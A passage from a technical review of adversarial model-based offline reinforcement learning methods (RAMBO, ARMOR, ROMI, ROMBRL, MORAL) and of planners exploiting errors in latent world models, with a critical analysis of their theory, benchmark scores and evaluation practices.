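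RAMBO's main scores depend on tests in the real environment, which offline learning is supposed to do without. For each dataset, Rigter and colleagues ran three settings five times each and reported the best average. The settings were two-step rollouts with the adversary, five-step rollouts with the adversary, and five-step rollouts with $\lambda = 0$, which switches the adversary off. They say such tuning is the most common practice for model-based offline methods.

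They also tried choosing the setting without any real tests, by picking the one with the lowest sum of the average value estimate at the end of training and the variance of that average over the last 100 iterations. They then trained five new policies with each chosen setting. The MuJoCo total fell to 785.5, only 12.5 points above MOReL's, a gap well within the variation between runs. On six datasets, this procedure chose the same setting as the real tests had. The new runs on those six scored 519.0 in total, compared with 512.9 originally, so lucky runs do not seem to explain much of RAMBO's higher score. The real tests apparently helped by identifying better settings.

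### Where the adversary helped

RAMBO scored 131.8 points higher on MuJoCo and 21.2 higher on AntMaze than it did without adversarial updates, and Rigter and colleagues describe adversarial training as crucial to its performance. But RAMBO's scores include the datasets on which switching the adversary off worked best, so these differences measure the gain from using the adversary only where it helped.

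The paper's appendix gives the results for each setting of $\lambda$. RAMBO did best with $\lambda = 0$, which removes the adversary, on four of the 12 MuJoCo datasets: the random dataset for HalfCheetah, and the random, medium and medium-replay datasets for Walker2D. The same setting was best on three of the six AntMaze mazes, and on two others RAMBO scored zero at every setting. The whole AntMaze gain comes from the remaining maze, Umaze, where RAMBO scored 25.0 with the adversary and 3.8 without it.

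A fairer test of the adversary keeps everything else the same. Adding up the appendix's results for five-step runs gives these totals:

| Datasets | Adversary on | Adversary off |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah (4) | 278.4 | 273.1 |
| Hopper (4) | 290.9 | 176.9 |
| Walker2D (4) | 170.8 | 234.2 |
| All MuJoCo (12) | 740.1 | 684.2 |
| AntMaze (6) | 35.0 | 45.8 |

The overall MuJoCo gain falls to 55.9 points, or about 1.3 standard errors. The gain also differs greatly between robots. On Hopper's medium-replay dataset, the adversary raised the score from 36.7 to 93.5, with standard deviations of about 10 across five runs, too large an effect to be chance. It made little difference on HalfCheetah, and Walker2D scored lower with it on all four datasets, though its scores varied a lot between runs.

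The figures Rigter and colleagues used to choose settings offline may help explain the trouble with Walker2D. On its medium-replay dataset, the sum of the average value estimate and its variance was 259 with the adversary off and 4.3 million with it on, while the score fell from 85.0 to 62.1. Unless the average estimate was in the millions, its standard deviation over the last 100 iterations must have been about 2,000. Estimates like these can't serve as lower bounds on the policy's value. *Model-based Offline RL via Robust Value-Aware Model Learning* (2026) later tracked the adversarial gradient and the value estimates during training.

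A slow adversary can also help the policy search. Rigter and colleagues compared RAMBO with COMBO, which directly lowers its value estimates for actions outside the data, on a task with a single action between −1 and 1. The data covered four narrow ranges of actions, and the best range gave an average reward of 1.5. Over 20 runs, RAMBO averaged 1.49 and COMBO 1.41. COMBO gave low values to the gaps between the ranges from the start, so its policy could get stuck in a worse range. RAMBO still overestimated the actions in the gaps after five iterations, so its policy could cross them before the adversary lowered their value. This early error in the inner optimisation helped the search but required more training. The adversarial weight in this test was 0.03, a hundred times the one used on D4RL, so the test does not show how quickly the adversary acts in the larger tasks.

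### Worst-case improvement over a reference policy

Many organisations that might use offline learning already have a working policy, such as a hand-written driving rule, and want to be sure that a new one won't be worse. RAMBO's objective doesn't provide this assurance. Its theorem compares the learned policy with policies that the data cover, and the existing policy may not be one of them. Xie, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2022), in *ARMOR*, proposed a different objective, which maximises the worst-case improvement over a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

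$$\hat\pi = \arg\max_{\pi \in \Pi}\ \min_{P \in \mathcal{M}_\alpha} \left( V_P^{\pi} - V_P^{\pi_{\text{ref}}} \right)$$

The set $\mathcal{M}_\alpha$ contains every model that fits the data to within a margin $\alpha$ of the best, judged by the likelihood of the recorded next states and the squared error in the rewards. The adversary must use the same model to evaluate both policies. Suppose the set contains two models, and the agent can choose among three policies:

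| Policy | Value in model 1 | Value in model 2 | Worst-case value | Worst-case improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 10 | 60 | 10 | 0 |
| Copy of the data | 30 | 30 | 30 | −30 |
| Reference with a small correction | 15 | 65 | 15 | 5 |

Ordinary worst-case planning copies the data, because that guarantees 30. If model 2 is correct, copying the data halves the performance of the existing system. ARMOR chooses the corrected reference, which does better than the existing policy in both models. However, it earns only 15 if model 1 is correct, whereas copying the data would earn 30.

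The guarantee follows from a short argument. Write $W_{\text{ref}}(\pi)$ for the worst-case improvement of a policy and $P^\star$ for the true environment. Then

$$V_{P^\star}^{\hat\pi} - V_{P^\star}^{\pi_{\text{ref}}} \;\ge\; W_{\text{ref}}(\hat\pi) \;\ge\; W_{\text{ref}}(\pi_{\text{ref}}) \;=\; 0$$

The first step is the usual lower bound, which holds if the true environment is in the set. The second holds because $\hat\pi$ has the highest worst-case improvement of all the policies considered, which include the reference. The last holds because the reference's improvement over itself is zero in every model. The argument doesn't assume coverage, so the data need not contain anything the reference does. It also works for every $\alpha$ large enough that the set includes the true environment. An unnecessarily large $\alpha$ may leave less room for improvement, but it can't make the result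 worse than the reference.

*Adversarial Model for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Bhardwaj, Xie and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a row of five cells. The agent starts in the middle. The reward is 0.1 at the left end and 1.0 at the right end, but the data contain only trips to the left. The reference policy always goes right. A typical offline method goes left because it has no evidence about the right. ARMOR's adversary selects the model in which the reference policy outperforms the learner by the most, so going right has a high reward in that model. The learner has to go right too to avoid falling behind.

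ARMOR also has a guarantee against other policies when $\alpha$ is set correctly. For any comparison policy $\pi^*$, with high probability,

$$V_{P^\star}^{\pi^*} - V_{P^\star}^{\hat\pi} \;\le\; c\left(\sqrt{C_{\pi^*}} + \sqrt{C_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}}\right)\frac{V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{\ln(|\mathcal{M}|/\delta)}{n}}$$

where $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible value and $c$ is a constant. This is nearly the same as Uehara and Sun's bound when the reference is the policy that collected the data. If the data cover the reference badly, its coverage coefficient makes the bound weak. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) extends the approach to data that record only the total reward of each run, with a variant of ARMOR that still needs coverage of only the best policy.

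### What ARMOR cannot improve

A guarantee of performing no worse than the reference policy is weak if the reference is bad, and Xie and colleagues prove that ARMOR cannot guarantee an improvement on some bad references. If the reference is the best policy for any single model in the set, no policy beats it in that model, so no policy can have a positive worst-case improvement over it.

The nominal model is one of these models. In Rigter and colleagues' earlier one-dimensional example, a policy trained in the nominal model exploited the model's errors by choosing an action near 1. If that policy is the best in the nominal model and is used as the reference, no other policy scores higher under ARMOR's objective. The same is true when the reference is a policy with the highest worst-case value or ARMOR's own output, so running ARMOR again on its output doesn't improve the policy.

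Xie and colleagues argue that the choice of reference defines the goal. Another goal is to minimise regret, the shortfall from the best policy for whichever model turns out to be true. With enough exploration, maximising return and minimising regret lead to the same policy, because the agent eventually learns which model is right. With a fixed dataset, the two goals can lead to different actions, and *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) gives an example.

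### ARMOR's algorithm and scores

Bhardwaj and colleagues approximate this objective with an adversary that consists of a single neural network model and two critics. Training starts with 100,000 updates that fit the model to the data. In the main experiments, the policy then starts as a clone of the behaviour in the data, which also serves as the reference. A million further steps update the adversary and the policy together. For a critic $f$ and model $P$, the adversary minimises

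$$\mathbb{E}\big[f(s,\pi(s)) - f(s,\pi_{\text{ref}}(s))\big] + \beta\big(\text{Bellman error of } f \text{ in } P + \lambda \cdot \text{misfit of } P \text{ to the data}\big)$$

The first term lowers the critic's estimate for the learner's actions relative to its estimate for the reference's. The Bellman error connects the critic to the model. It is the squared difference between the critic's estimate and the model's predicted reward plus the critic's discounted estimate at the predicted next state. Suppose the first term has lowered the estimate for an action from 50 to 45, but the model still predicts an outcome worth 50. Training can reduce the error by raising the estimate or by making the model predict a worse outcome. In the second case, the model becomes adversarial without a separate model gradient like RAMBO's.

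The adversary's learning rate is a thousand times the policy's, so that it can keep up as the policy changes. ARMOR also runs both the learner and the reference in the model for up to the full length of an episode, whereas RAMBO stops after two or five steps. As a check, Bhardwaj and colleagues set $\lambda = 0$, so that the model no longer has to fit the data. The learner's only safe response is then to imitate the reference. On three expert datasets, the learner scored within one point of behaviour cloning, as the theory predicts.

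The table below gives total scores on the nine MuJoCo datasets that Bhardwaj and colleagues used, which exclude the random datasets. ATAC is a model-free method with a similar relative objective and an adversarial critic.

| Method | Total on nine MuJoCo datasets |
|---|---|
| ATAC | 792.4 |
| ARMOR | 788.6 |
| ARMOR, model not adversarial | 762.3 |
| RAMBO | 753.1 |
| COMBO | 738.3 |

ARMOR did about as well as ATAC, so these totals don't show any benefit from a model. Making the model adversarial added 26.3 points, of which 21.6 came from the medium-replay datasets for Hopper and Walker2D. Bhardwaj and colleagues say the version without an adversarial model did surprisingly well, since in theory it could do arbitrarily badly. They suspect that the adversarial critics, which this version keeps, provide much of the pessimism. ARMOR's scores are therefore weak evidence about how well its model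 finds the worst case.

Bhardwaj and colleagues also tested the improvement property on 14 datasets, including eight from a simulated robot hand. They cloned each reference policy from expert behaviour so that it would take actions outside the training data. ARMOR was no worse than the reference on all 14 datasets and better on five. The benefit was clearest on three of the hand's tasks, where ARMOR had made almost no progress with a reference cloned from the training data.

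However, the criterion for "no worse" was lenient because it required only that the confidence intervals overlap. A learner with an interval of 80 to 96 would pass against a reference with an interval of 92 to 108. The learner also had an initial advantage, because its policy added a learned correction to the reference's action. When Bhardwaj and colleagues instead initialized the policy by cloning the reference's actions on the recorded states, it still matched or beat the reference on some tasks but could be far worse on others.

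ARMOR usually improved on weak reference policies but often scored well below what the data allowed. On Hopper's medium-replay dataset, a randomly initialised network scored 1.2, and ARMOR scored between 1.3 and 57.6 with that network as its reference, depending on $\beta$. With a reference cloned from the same data, ARMOR scored 97.1. This is consistent with the theoretical bound, which becomes weaker when the data cover the reference poorly.

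### When the adversary is too weak

Bhardwaj and colleagues acknowledge that the improvement property would break if the adversary were far from solving the inner problem. Let $U_{\text{ref}}(\pi)$ be the improvement of $\pi$ over the reference policy, measured in the model that the adversary finds. The reference scores zero because its improvement over itself is zero in any model, so a successful outer search still returns a policy with $U_{\text{ref}}(\hat\pi) \ge 0$.

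The first step of the proof fails because the true improvement is at least $W_{\text{ref}}(\hat\pi)$ but may be less than $U_{\text{ref}}(\hat\pi)$. Suppose the adversary finds a model in which a new policy improves on the reference by 8, but misses a permitted model in which the policy does 12 worse than the reference. An exact method would rank the reference above the new policy, but the approximate method ranks it below. If the missed model is the true one, performance drops by 12. More generally, if the inner optimisation error at the chosen policy is $e$, the guarantee allows a loss of up to $e$.

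A poor outer search can also break the property by returning a policy with a negative $U_{\text{ref}}$ when it could have returned the reference, which scores zero. This may have happened when the learner started from a clone, since cloning on the recorded states poorly approximates a reference that acts outside the data. The scores alone don't distinguish this failure from a weak adversary.

A weak adversary can overestimate the worst-case improvement of every policy except the reference, so it biases the search away from the reference.

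## Experiments that diagnose and change how the adversary is trained

RAMBO's D4RL experiments used only two adversarial weights, 0 and 0.0003, so they don't show what a stronger adversary would do. *Model-based Offline RL via Robust Value-Aware Model Learning* reports results from rerunning RAMBO on nine D4RL datasets with weights of 0, 0.0003, 0.005, 0.05 and 0.1. On HalfCheetah's medium-expert dataset, weights up to 0.005 barely changed the policy's value estimates. At 0.05 and 0.1, the estimates diverged to very negative numbers. At 0.1, the gradient of the adversarial loss also exploded, and training collapsed. Gradients exploded on two of the nine datasets at a weight of 0.05 (both from Hopper) and on seven at 0.1.

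The paper's two reasons are that a fixed weight is a poor substitute for a multiplier that adjusts to enforce a limit, and that the model gradient pushes predictions towards regions where the value drops sharply. A feedback loop probably makes this worse. When the adversary makes the model predict a bad state, the critic lowers its estimates for the states that lead there, which gives the adversary even lower values to aim for.

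None of the weights tested in the paper produced moderate pessimism. But the paper didn't test any weights between 0.005 and 0.05, a range that includes the 0.03 that worked in RAMBO's single-action test.

### A conflict with RAMBO's own ablation

According to the paper's appendix, the three smallest weights made almost no difference to scores or value estimates across the nine datasets. RAMBO's original results for five-step runs conflict with this on some of the datasets. The value figure below, which was used to choose settings offline, is the average value estimate late in training plus its variance.

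| Dataset | Score, weight 0 | Score, weight 0.0003 | Value figure, weight 0 | Value figure, weight 0.0003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah medium-expert | 92.9 | 93.7 | 1,013 | 1,009 |
| Hopper medium | 47.5 | 92.8 | 314 | 300 |
| Hopper medium-replay | 36.7 | 93.5 | 263 | 309 |
| Walker2D medium | 86.9 | 76.8 | 339 | 2,124 |
| Walker2D medium-replay | 85.0 | 62.1 | 259 | 4.3 million |

The two accounts agree on HalfCheetah, the example in the newer paper's main text. On Hopper, they roughly agree about the value estimates but conflict about the scores, which about doubled on one dataset and rose by 57 points on the other. On Walker2D, they conflict about the value estimates too, although the scores varied a lot between runs.

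The Hopper results also show why stable value estimates are weak evidence that an adversary has no effect. On the medium-replay dataset, the value estimate was similar with and without the adversary, but the policy trained without it performed far worse in the real environment. The adversary seems to have led training to a policy whose real performance came closer to its predicted value.

Differences in implementation may explain the conflict. The reruns used another codebase and trained for one million steps, while the original experiments made two million policy updates. RAMBO scored 77.2 on Hopper's medium-replay dataset in the newer paper's main comparison, against 96.6 originally. Both papers found that large weights destabilise training, but the newer paper's claim that small weights do almost nothing does not hold for the original implementation.

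### ROMI's replacement for the model gradient

The paper proposes a different way to train the model, called ROMI. For each recorded transition, ROMI draws 10 random states within a distance $\xi$ of the recorded next state $s'$ and finds the one with the lowest estimated value. It then tries to make the value of the model's prediction match that lowest value, by reducing

$$\mathbb{E}_{D}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\hat s' \sim \hat P(\cdot \mid s,a)}\big[\hat V(\hat s')\big] - \min_{i=1,\dots,10} \hat V(\tilde s'_i)\Big)^2$$

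where $\tilde s'_i$ are the sampled states. Suppose the recorded next state has a value of 50, and the values of the samples range from 46 to 53. The model should then predict a next state worth 46. If its prediction is worth only 40, the loss pushes the value back up. RAMBO's model gradient has no such target and always pushes down.

Ten samples are a weak search in a space with many dimensions, and a HalfCheetah state has 17. If the value falls steadily in one direction and the samples are spread evenly through the ball, the lowest of 10 samples captures only about a third of the drop at the worst state in the ball, and the lowest of 30 captures a little under half. In the paper's tests on six datasets, average scores were about 99 with 10, 20 or 30 samples, so a better search made no clear difference.

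Matching a value is not enough to make a prediction realistic, because many impossible states may also be worth 46. ROMI therefore trains the model by maximum likelihood instead of directly on this loss. A second network gives each transition a weight between 0.5 and 2, chosen to reduce the loss. Suppose the same state and action appear twice in the data, with next states of 40 and 60, and lower states are worse. The model's average prediction would be 50 with equal weights, but 44 if the transition to 40 had a weight of 2 and the transition to 60 had a weight of 0.5.

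This limits how pessimistic the model can become. D4RL's simulated robots are deterministic, so the same state and action always lead to the same next state. A network flexible enough to fit every transition exactly would make the same predictions on the data whatever the weights. The weights can matter only through errors that remain in the fit and predictions away from the data. They had some effect, since a larger $\xi$ gave lower value estimates on HalfCheetah's medium-expert dataset. But the paper doesn't report how close the predicted values came to their targets.

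### Does the ball contain the worst case?

ROMI's theoretical justification is its Proposition 4.1. The uncertainty set limits the Wasserstein-1 distance from the nominal model, which is the smallest average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. The proposition states that the worst model in this set gives the same value as a search of the ball around each nominal next state:

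$$\min_{P \in \mathcal{M}_\xi} \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim P(\cdot \mid s,a)}\big[\hat V(s')\big] \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim \hat P_{\mathrm{MLE}}(\cdot \mid s,a)}\Big[\min_{\|\hat s - s'\| \le \xi} \hat V(\hat s)\Big]$$

An example shows that this is false in general. Let the nominal model predict a next state of 0 with certainty, and let $\xi = r$. States below $2r$ have value 0, and all other states have value −1. Every state in the ball has value 0, so the right-hand side is 0. But the adversary can leave half the probability at 0 and move the other half to $2r$. The average distance moved is $r$, which is within the limit, and the expected value is −0.5.

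The proof contains no extra assumption that would exclude this example. It rewrites the left-hand side using a multiplier $\lambda$ for the distance limit, which in the example gives

$$\sup_{\lambda \ge 0}\Big\{ \min_x \big[\hat V(x) + \lambda |x|\big] - \lambda r \Big\} = -\tfrac{1}{2}$$

This is the correct worst-case value. The proof then equates the two sides because the search over the ball leads to the same expression. In general, though, this expression is only a lower bound on the ball's minimum. Here the expression equals −0.5, while the minimum is 0.

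The proposition would still fail under the paper's assumption, made elsewhere, that values change at a limited rate as the state changes. If the value fell in a straight line from 0 at $r$ to −1 at $2r$, the two sides of the equality would be 0 and −0.5. The equality holds if the value is linear and the state space has no boundary. It also holds for an uncertainty set that limits how far any probability can move from the nominal outcome, rather than the average distance it moves.

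The proof also applies the limit to each state-action pair separately, although the paper defines it as an average over the dataset. If two pairs are equally common, the adversary could use the whole allowance on one of them. In the example, it could then move all the probability to $2r$ and lower the value to −1.

Both problems can raise the ball's minimum above the Wasserstein minimum, possibly by a lot, and neither can push it below. ROMI can therefore have a large inner optimisation error even if it searches the ball perfectly. The radius $\xi$ still controls the amount of pessimism, but it doesn't measure pessimism over the stated set of models.

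A second proposition bounds how far ROMI's value estimates can exceed what the paper calls the true value, but the proof defines that value using the nominal model. If the nominal model overestimates a policy's value, ROMI's estimates can too without violating the bound.

### ROMI's scores

The paper compares ROMI with other methods over five runs of one million steps. NeoRL is a benchmark whose data come from more cautious policies and cover less of the environment. MOBILE and Count-MORL are model-based methods that penalise uncertain predictions. The table gives total scores.

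| Method | D4RL MuJoCo (12 datasets) | NeoRL (9 datasets) |
|---|---|---|
| ROMI | 953.5 | 472.2 |
| Count-MORL | 927.5 | not tested |
| MOBILE | 857.7 | 456.4 |
| RAMBO | 804.1 | 382.8 |
| IQL | 710.2 | 461.2 |
| CQL | 709.1 | 466.3 |

ROMI beat RAMBO on every NeoRL dataset and every D4RL dataset but one, where they tied. More than half of its 149-point lead on D4RL came from three datasets, Walker2D random and medium-expert and Hopper medium-replay. On NeoRL, its lead over CQL was only 5.9 points, which is within the variation between runs. On AntMaze, ROMI's scores add up to 190.9 (the paper gives 186.5), about twice RAMBO's 94.6 but about half the 378.0 that IQL scored in RAMBO's original comparison.

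The length of training affects the comparison with MOBILE. MOBILE's own paper used three million steps, while the reruns used one million. On the nine D4RL datasets that exclude random data, ROMI averaged 95.7 and the rerun of MOBILE averaged 85.1. Chen and colleagues quote a published average of 95.9 for MOBILE on the same datasets, which suggests that ROMI reaches a similar level sooner but may not reach a higher one.

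ROMI also chose $\xi$ by testing in the real environment, trying four values on each dataset and keeping the one with the best score. The chosen value was 1.0 for three of the four Hopper datasets and 0.01, the smallest value tried, for all four Walker2D datasets. This matches RAMBO's ablation, where the adversary helped most on Hopper and switching it off often worked best on Walker2D. The useful amount of pessimism therefore seems to depend on the robot, since two quite different adversaries show the same pattern.

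The experiments do not isolate the effect of the pessimistic target. The paper reports that removing the adaptive weighting increased prediction errors and lowered scores on two datasets, but it includes no experiment that keeps the weighting and sets $\xi$ to zero. ROMI also takes the reward function as known, while RAMBO's original model had to predict it.

The evidence on stability is better. In the paper's experiments on two datasets, neither the gradients nor the value estimates diverged at the tested values of $\xi$, which ranged from 0.01 to 10. Each round of training took about 20–30% longer than with RAMBO.

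### Anticipating the adversary's response

Chen and colleagues kept the model gradient and changed the policy's update instead. In their algorithm, ROMBRL, the policy takes into account how the model will respond to a change in the policy. It also anticipates how the multiplier $\lambda$ will respond. The multiplier rises when the model's divergence from the nominal model exceeds the limit $\epsilon$, and falls when the divergence is below it. Chen and colleagues compared this with two simpler rules:

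| Update rule | Multiplier | Response that the policy anticipates |
|---|---|---|
| Alternating | Fixed | None |
| Unconstrained Stackelberg | Fixed | The model's |
| Constrained Stackelberg (ROMBRL) | Adjusted during training | The model's and the multiplier's |

The earlier example, in which moving the model a distance $t$ lowers a policy's value by $ct$ and the limit allows $t = 1$, shows how the rules differ. Let the sensitivity $c$ be 20 and the multiplier be 10, so that the model stops exactly at the limit. If a small change to the policy raises $c$ to 21, the true worst-case value falls by 1. A rule that accounts for the model's response but treats the multiplier as fixed predicts that the model will move to 1.05 and the value will fall by about 2, which is about twice the true fall. ROMBRL also accounts for the multiplier rising to 10.5, which keeps the model at 1, so it predicts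 the correct fall.

Calculating the change with the model held fixed, as alternating updates do, would also give a fall of 1 here. The two results agree because of the envelope theorem. If the limit on the model doesn't depend on the policy, and each policy has a unique worst-case model, a small change in the policy affects its worst-case value as if that model were fixed. Substituting an exact best response into Chen and colleagues' formula makes the extra term zero, so anticipation can help only while the adversary has not reached its best response.

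When Chen and colleagues compared three update rules on Walker2D's medium dataset, the alternating rule gave the lowest return, unconstrained Stackelberg updates did slightly better, and ROMBRL's updates did much better. They conclude that robustness depends on anticipating how the limit will respond. But ROMBRL is also the only one of the three that adjusts the multiplier. They did not test alternating updates with an adjusted multiplier, a comparison that could separate the two effects. The result also comes from a single dataset.

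### Making the update affordable

ROMBRL approximates the second derivatives in the extra term with products of first derivatives, which take less computation. The resulting matrix has a simple structure, so a standard identity lets ROMBRL apply the inverse used in the policy's update without storing the full matrix. The computation then grows linearly with the number of parameters. In Chen and colleagues' timings, one round of training took 31.9 milliseconds for ROMBRL, 28.1 for RAMBO and 18.0 for MOBILE.

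They argue that the error in part of this approximation depends only on immediate rewards, so it should be negligible when rewards are rare. But their derivation treats expected future reward as independent of the next state, when in fact the adversary works by choosing next states with low expected future reward. The approximation may still be useful in practice, but this argument doesn't show that its error is small.

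ROMBRL used $\epsilon = 10$ in all main experiments. For HalfCheetah, the model predicts 18 numbers, including the reward. If it outputs Gaussian distributions of fixed width, $\epsilon = 10$ lets the adversary shift every predicted number by about one standard deviation on every recorded transition. RAMBO's weight of 0.0003 allowed a shift of only 0.0003 standard deviations in the simple case considered earlier. ROMBRL's adversary therefore has much more freedom near the data. However, at this $\epsilon$, the performance theorem's bound is hundreds of times larger than the largest possible value.

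ROMBRL's performance also depended on how fast the adversarial model was updated relative to the policy. On Hopper's medium-replay dataset, scores were high when the model's learning rate was a hundred times the policy's, but fell to about 3 when both rates were 0.01. The model still has to adapt quickly enough to track changes in the policy, even though the policy's updates account for the model's response.

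### Performance under noise

Chen and colleagues tested robustness by adding Gaussian noise to each change in the simulated robot's state. The noise had a standard deviation of 5% of the change, so if a joint angle moved by 0.2 in one step, the typical error was 0.01. The table gives average scores, and its nine-dataset columns leave out the random datasets. RORL and EDAC are model-free methods.

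| Method | 12 datasets, with noise | 9 datasets, no noise | 9 datasets, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROMBRL | 77.7 | 92.8 | 93.4 |
| MOBILE | 70.7 | 95.9 | 85.3 |
| RORL | 62.3 | 89.5 | 78.7 |
| CQL | 60.7 | 80.4 | 77.5 |
| RAMBO | 55.8 | 82.7 | 66.0 |
| EDAC | 53.7 | 93.0 | 68.3 |

With noise, ROMBRL had the highest average score and ranked first on seven of the 12 datasets. About 60% of its lead over RAMBO came from two Walker2D datasets, medium (79.4 against 13.7) and medium-expert (110.7 against 19.5). Without noise, ROMBRL was slightly behind MOBILE and level with EDAC. Chen and colleagues regard this small loss as an expected result of optimising for the worst case.

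The table measures the effect of noise on the other methods less reliably than it appears to. Their scores without noise come from a public repository, while Chen and colleagues produced the scores with noise themselves, so the gap between the scores also includes any difference between the two sets of training runs. MOBILE scored 85.3 with noise, almost the same as the 85.1 it averaged without noise in the shorter runs of the ROMI experiments. Testing the same trained policies with and without noise would show how much of MOBILE's apparent drop came from the noise.

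None of these tests measured worst-case performance. Random errors partly cancel, so over 100 steps, independent errors of typical size 1 add up to about 10. An adversary that always pushed in the same direction would reach 100, and it could also wait until the robot was most vulnerable. ROMBRL's average was slightly higher with 5% noise than without noise, which suggests that this was not a severe test for it. Doubling the noise on the four Hopper datasets did not lower its scores. Chen and colleagues did not train a new adversary against the finished policies, as Pinto and colleagues had done for RARL, and they did not estimate the inner optimisation error.

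The size of the uncertainty set did matter under stronger noise. On Hopper's medium-replay dataset with 20% noise, $\epsilon = 1$ gave poor results, and raising it to 20 or 50 restored much of the performance. This is what we would expect from worst-case planning, but Chen and colleagues had to test in the noisy environment to find out which value worked.

### Controlling a simulated fusion reactor

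Chen and colleagues also tested the methods on a tokamak, a device that uses magnetic fields to confine the hot plasma needed for nuclear fusion. The policy had to make one of three quantities follow a target taken from nine recorded experiments at the DIII-D tokamak in San Diego. The quantities were the plasma's density, its rotation, and $\beta_N$, a normalised ratio of plasma pressure to magnetic pressure. The table gives the tracking error (lower is better), with noise added as before.

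| Method | $\beta_N$ | Density | Rotation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROMBRL | 70.9 | 60.0 | 10.6 | 47.1 |
| CQL | 78.4 | 87.3 | 39.2 | 68.3 |
| COMBO | 84.3 | 67.0 | 69.6 | 73.6 |
| EDAC | 63.4 | 112.5 | 95.4 | 90.4 |
| MOBILE | 133.9 | 75.0 | 257.6 | 155.5 |
| RAMBO | 121.1 | 81.3 | 300.3 | 167.6 |

ROMBRL had the lowest error on density and rotation, but EDAC did better on $\beta_N$. RAMBO's average error was more than three times ROMBRL's, mainly because of the rotation task, where RAMBO's standard deviation across runs was 260.5.

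These tasks are harder than the robot tasks in that the simulated plasma behaves randomly even without added noise. But the "real" environment in the test was itself a set of neural networks fitted to data from DIII-D. The results therefore show how well the policies handled differences between their own model and this simulator, but not how well they would handle differences between the simulator and a real reactor.

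The comparison may also be unfair to RAMBO. Chen and colleagues did not tune any method for these tasks, and reused the settings from Walker2D's medium-expert dataset because its data seemed the most similar. RAMBO had scored only 19.5 on that dataset with noise, so its settings were probably a poor starting point.

### Choosing from a small set of models

MORAL (2025) makes the adversary's task much easier by having it select from an ensemble, a group of models trained on the same data, whereas RAMBO picks members of its ensemble at random. With five fixed members, the adversary can evaluate the policy in each one and pick the one with the lowest value. This requires no gradient descent, so the adversary cannot get stuck in a local minimum. The remaining inner error comes from estimating the five values, for example with too few runs or an inaccurate critic.

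The drawback is that the worst of five models may be far from the worst model that fits the data. Suppose the five models' estimates of an unfamiliar plan's value are 40, 42, 45, 47 and 50, and its true value is 10. The adversary correctly selects the model that gives 40, but that estimate is still 30 too high. A gradient-based adversary might find a model that gives 10, but this one can only choose among the five. The outer problem of finding the best policy isn't easy with a small set either, since Li's proof that it is NP-hard needs only two models.

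Adding models to the ensemble helps if their errors differ. If each of five models had an independent one-in-two chance of overestimating an unfamiliar plan, all five would overestimate it about 3% of the time. Models that share an architecture and a dataset tend to make similar errors, so the true rate is probably higher. Even at that rate, a planner that compares a thousand unfamiliar plans would find about 31 that every model overestimates, and it would favour the ones they overestimate most.

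## Tests in which a planner searches for the model's errors

A planner can find errors that remain in a world model after training. Researchers freeze the model, let the planner search it for the action sequence with the best predicted outcome, and then execute that sequence in the simulator. If the model predicted success and the plan fails, the search has found an error that affects planning. A plan that succeeds is less conclusive, because a longer search might still find one that fails.

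### Planning in a latent world model

A latent world model predicts short vectors instead of images. An encoder turns each camera image, including one of the goal, into such a vector, called the latent state, and a predictor computes the next latent state from the current one and an action. The predicted cost of a plan is the squared distance between its last predicted latent state and the goal's:

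$$\hat c(a_1,\dots,a_H) = \lVert \hat z_{H+1} - z_{\text{goal}} \rVert^2$$

Gradient-based planning starts from a random action sequence and follows the gradient of this cost. Agrawal and colleagues take 100 gradient steps per plan. The cross-entropy method (CEM), a common sampling method, usually draws 300 action sequences from a normal distribution, keeps the 30 with the lowest predicted cost, and fits a new distribution to those 30. After 30 iterations, or 9,000 candidates, it returns the mean of the last distribution as its plan. A related method, MPPI, averages the candidates, giving more weight to those with lower costs.

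Neither kind of planner has access to the true cost. If every plan's predicted cost is within 3 of its true cost, the chosen plan can cost at most 6 more than the best one, because the model may underestimate the chosen plan's cost by 3 and overestimate the best plan's by 3. *A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models* (2026) proves a bound of this kind for latent models. Over $T$ steps, the extra cost is at most proportional to $T$ times the square root of the largest prediction error for any action. Training lowers the error on the recorded actions, but the error can stay large for actions that are rare in the data.

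### Longer searches can lose good plans

Tian and colleagues measured how often this happens. They ran CEM on released world models and executed its current plan after every iteration, always from the same starting state. Each plan had 25 actions in five blocks of five, and the models predicted one latent state per block.

CEM's success rate dropped most on Wall, a task in which an agent must pass through a door between two rooms. The model was DINO-WM, released by Zhou and colleagues in 2024, which uses a pre-trained image encoder. Over 148 problems, the success rate peaked at 0.56 after 11 iterations and fell to 0.39 after 30, while the predicted cost kept falling. After 60 iterations, the success rate was 0.28. With another model, LeWM, it fell less, from 0.68 to 0.64 on Cube, where a robot arm moves a cube, and from 0.80 to 0.77 on TwoRoom, another task with a door.

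Tian and colleagues define the adversarial rate as follows. Of the problems solved by the plan from at least one iteration, it is the share that the final plan fails. On Wall, CEM solved 122 problems at some iteration, but its final plan failed on 64 of them, a rate of 52%. Across the 13 combinations of world model, task and planner they tested, the rate was between 14% and 68% in seven and at most 8% in the other six.

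This measure compares the final plan with the best of 30 attempts, so it exaggerates the harm from searching too long. On Wall, 82% of the problems had a successful plan at some iteration, but no single iteration solved more than 56%. Many plans must have switched between success and failure, and some would have done so even if the search had changed them at random. Stopping every search at the best single iteration would have solved about 25 more problems than the final plans did, not the 64 that this measure implies. The rise in the true cost after iteration 11 is better evidence of exploitation, because it doesn't depend on picking the best attempt for each problem.

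The boundary between the two groups is also uncertain. The lowest rate in the first group (15 of 104 problems) is only about 1.5 standard errors above the highest rate in the second (15 of 178). However, when Tian and colleagues retested ten of the combinations on separate problems, they found the same two groups.

On Wall, the true difference in cost between two candidates from the same iteration averaged 85% of the predicted difference at iteration 10, but only 44% at iteration 20. By then, CEM was selecting mostly on the model's errors, probably because the surviving candidates had become similar and the real differences between them were small.

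### Why the model's predictions don't reveal the failures

One remedy is to reject plans that look suspicious. Tian and colleagues tested several scores of suspiciousness on the problems that CEM had solved at some point. They evaluated each score by the probability that it ranked a failing plan as more suspicious than a successful one, which is 0.5 for random guessing.

| Score | Wall | Cube |
|---|---|---|
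| Predicted cost | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Distance of the predicted end from the training data | 0.47 | 0.46 |
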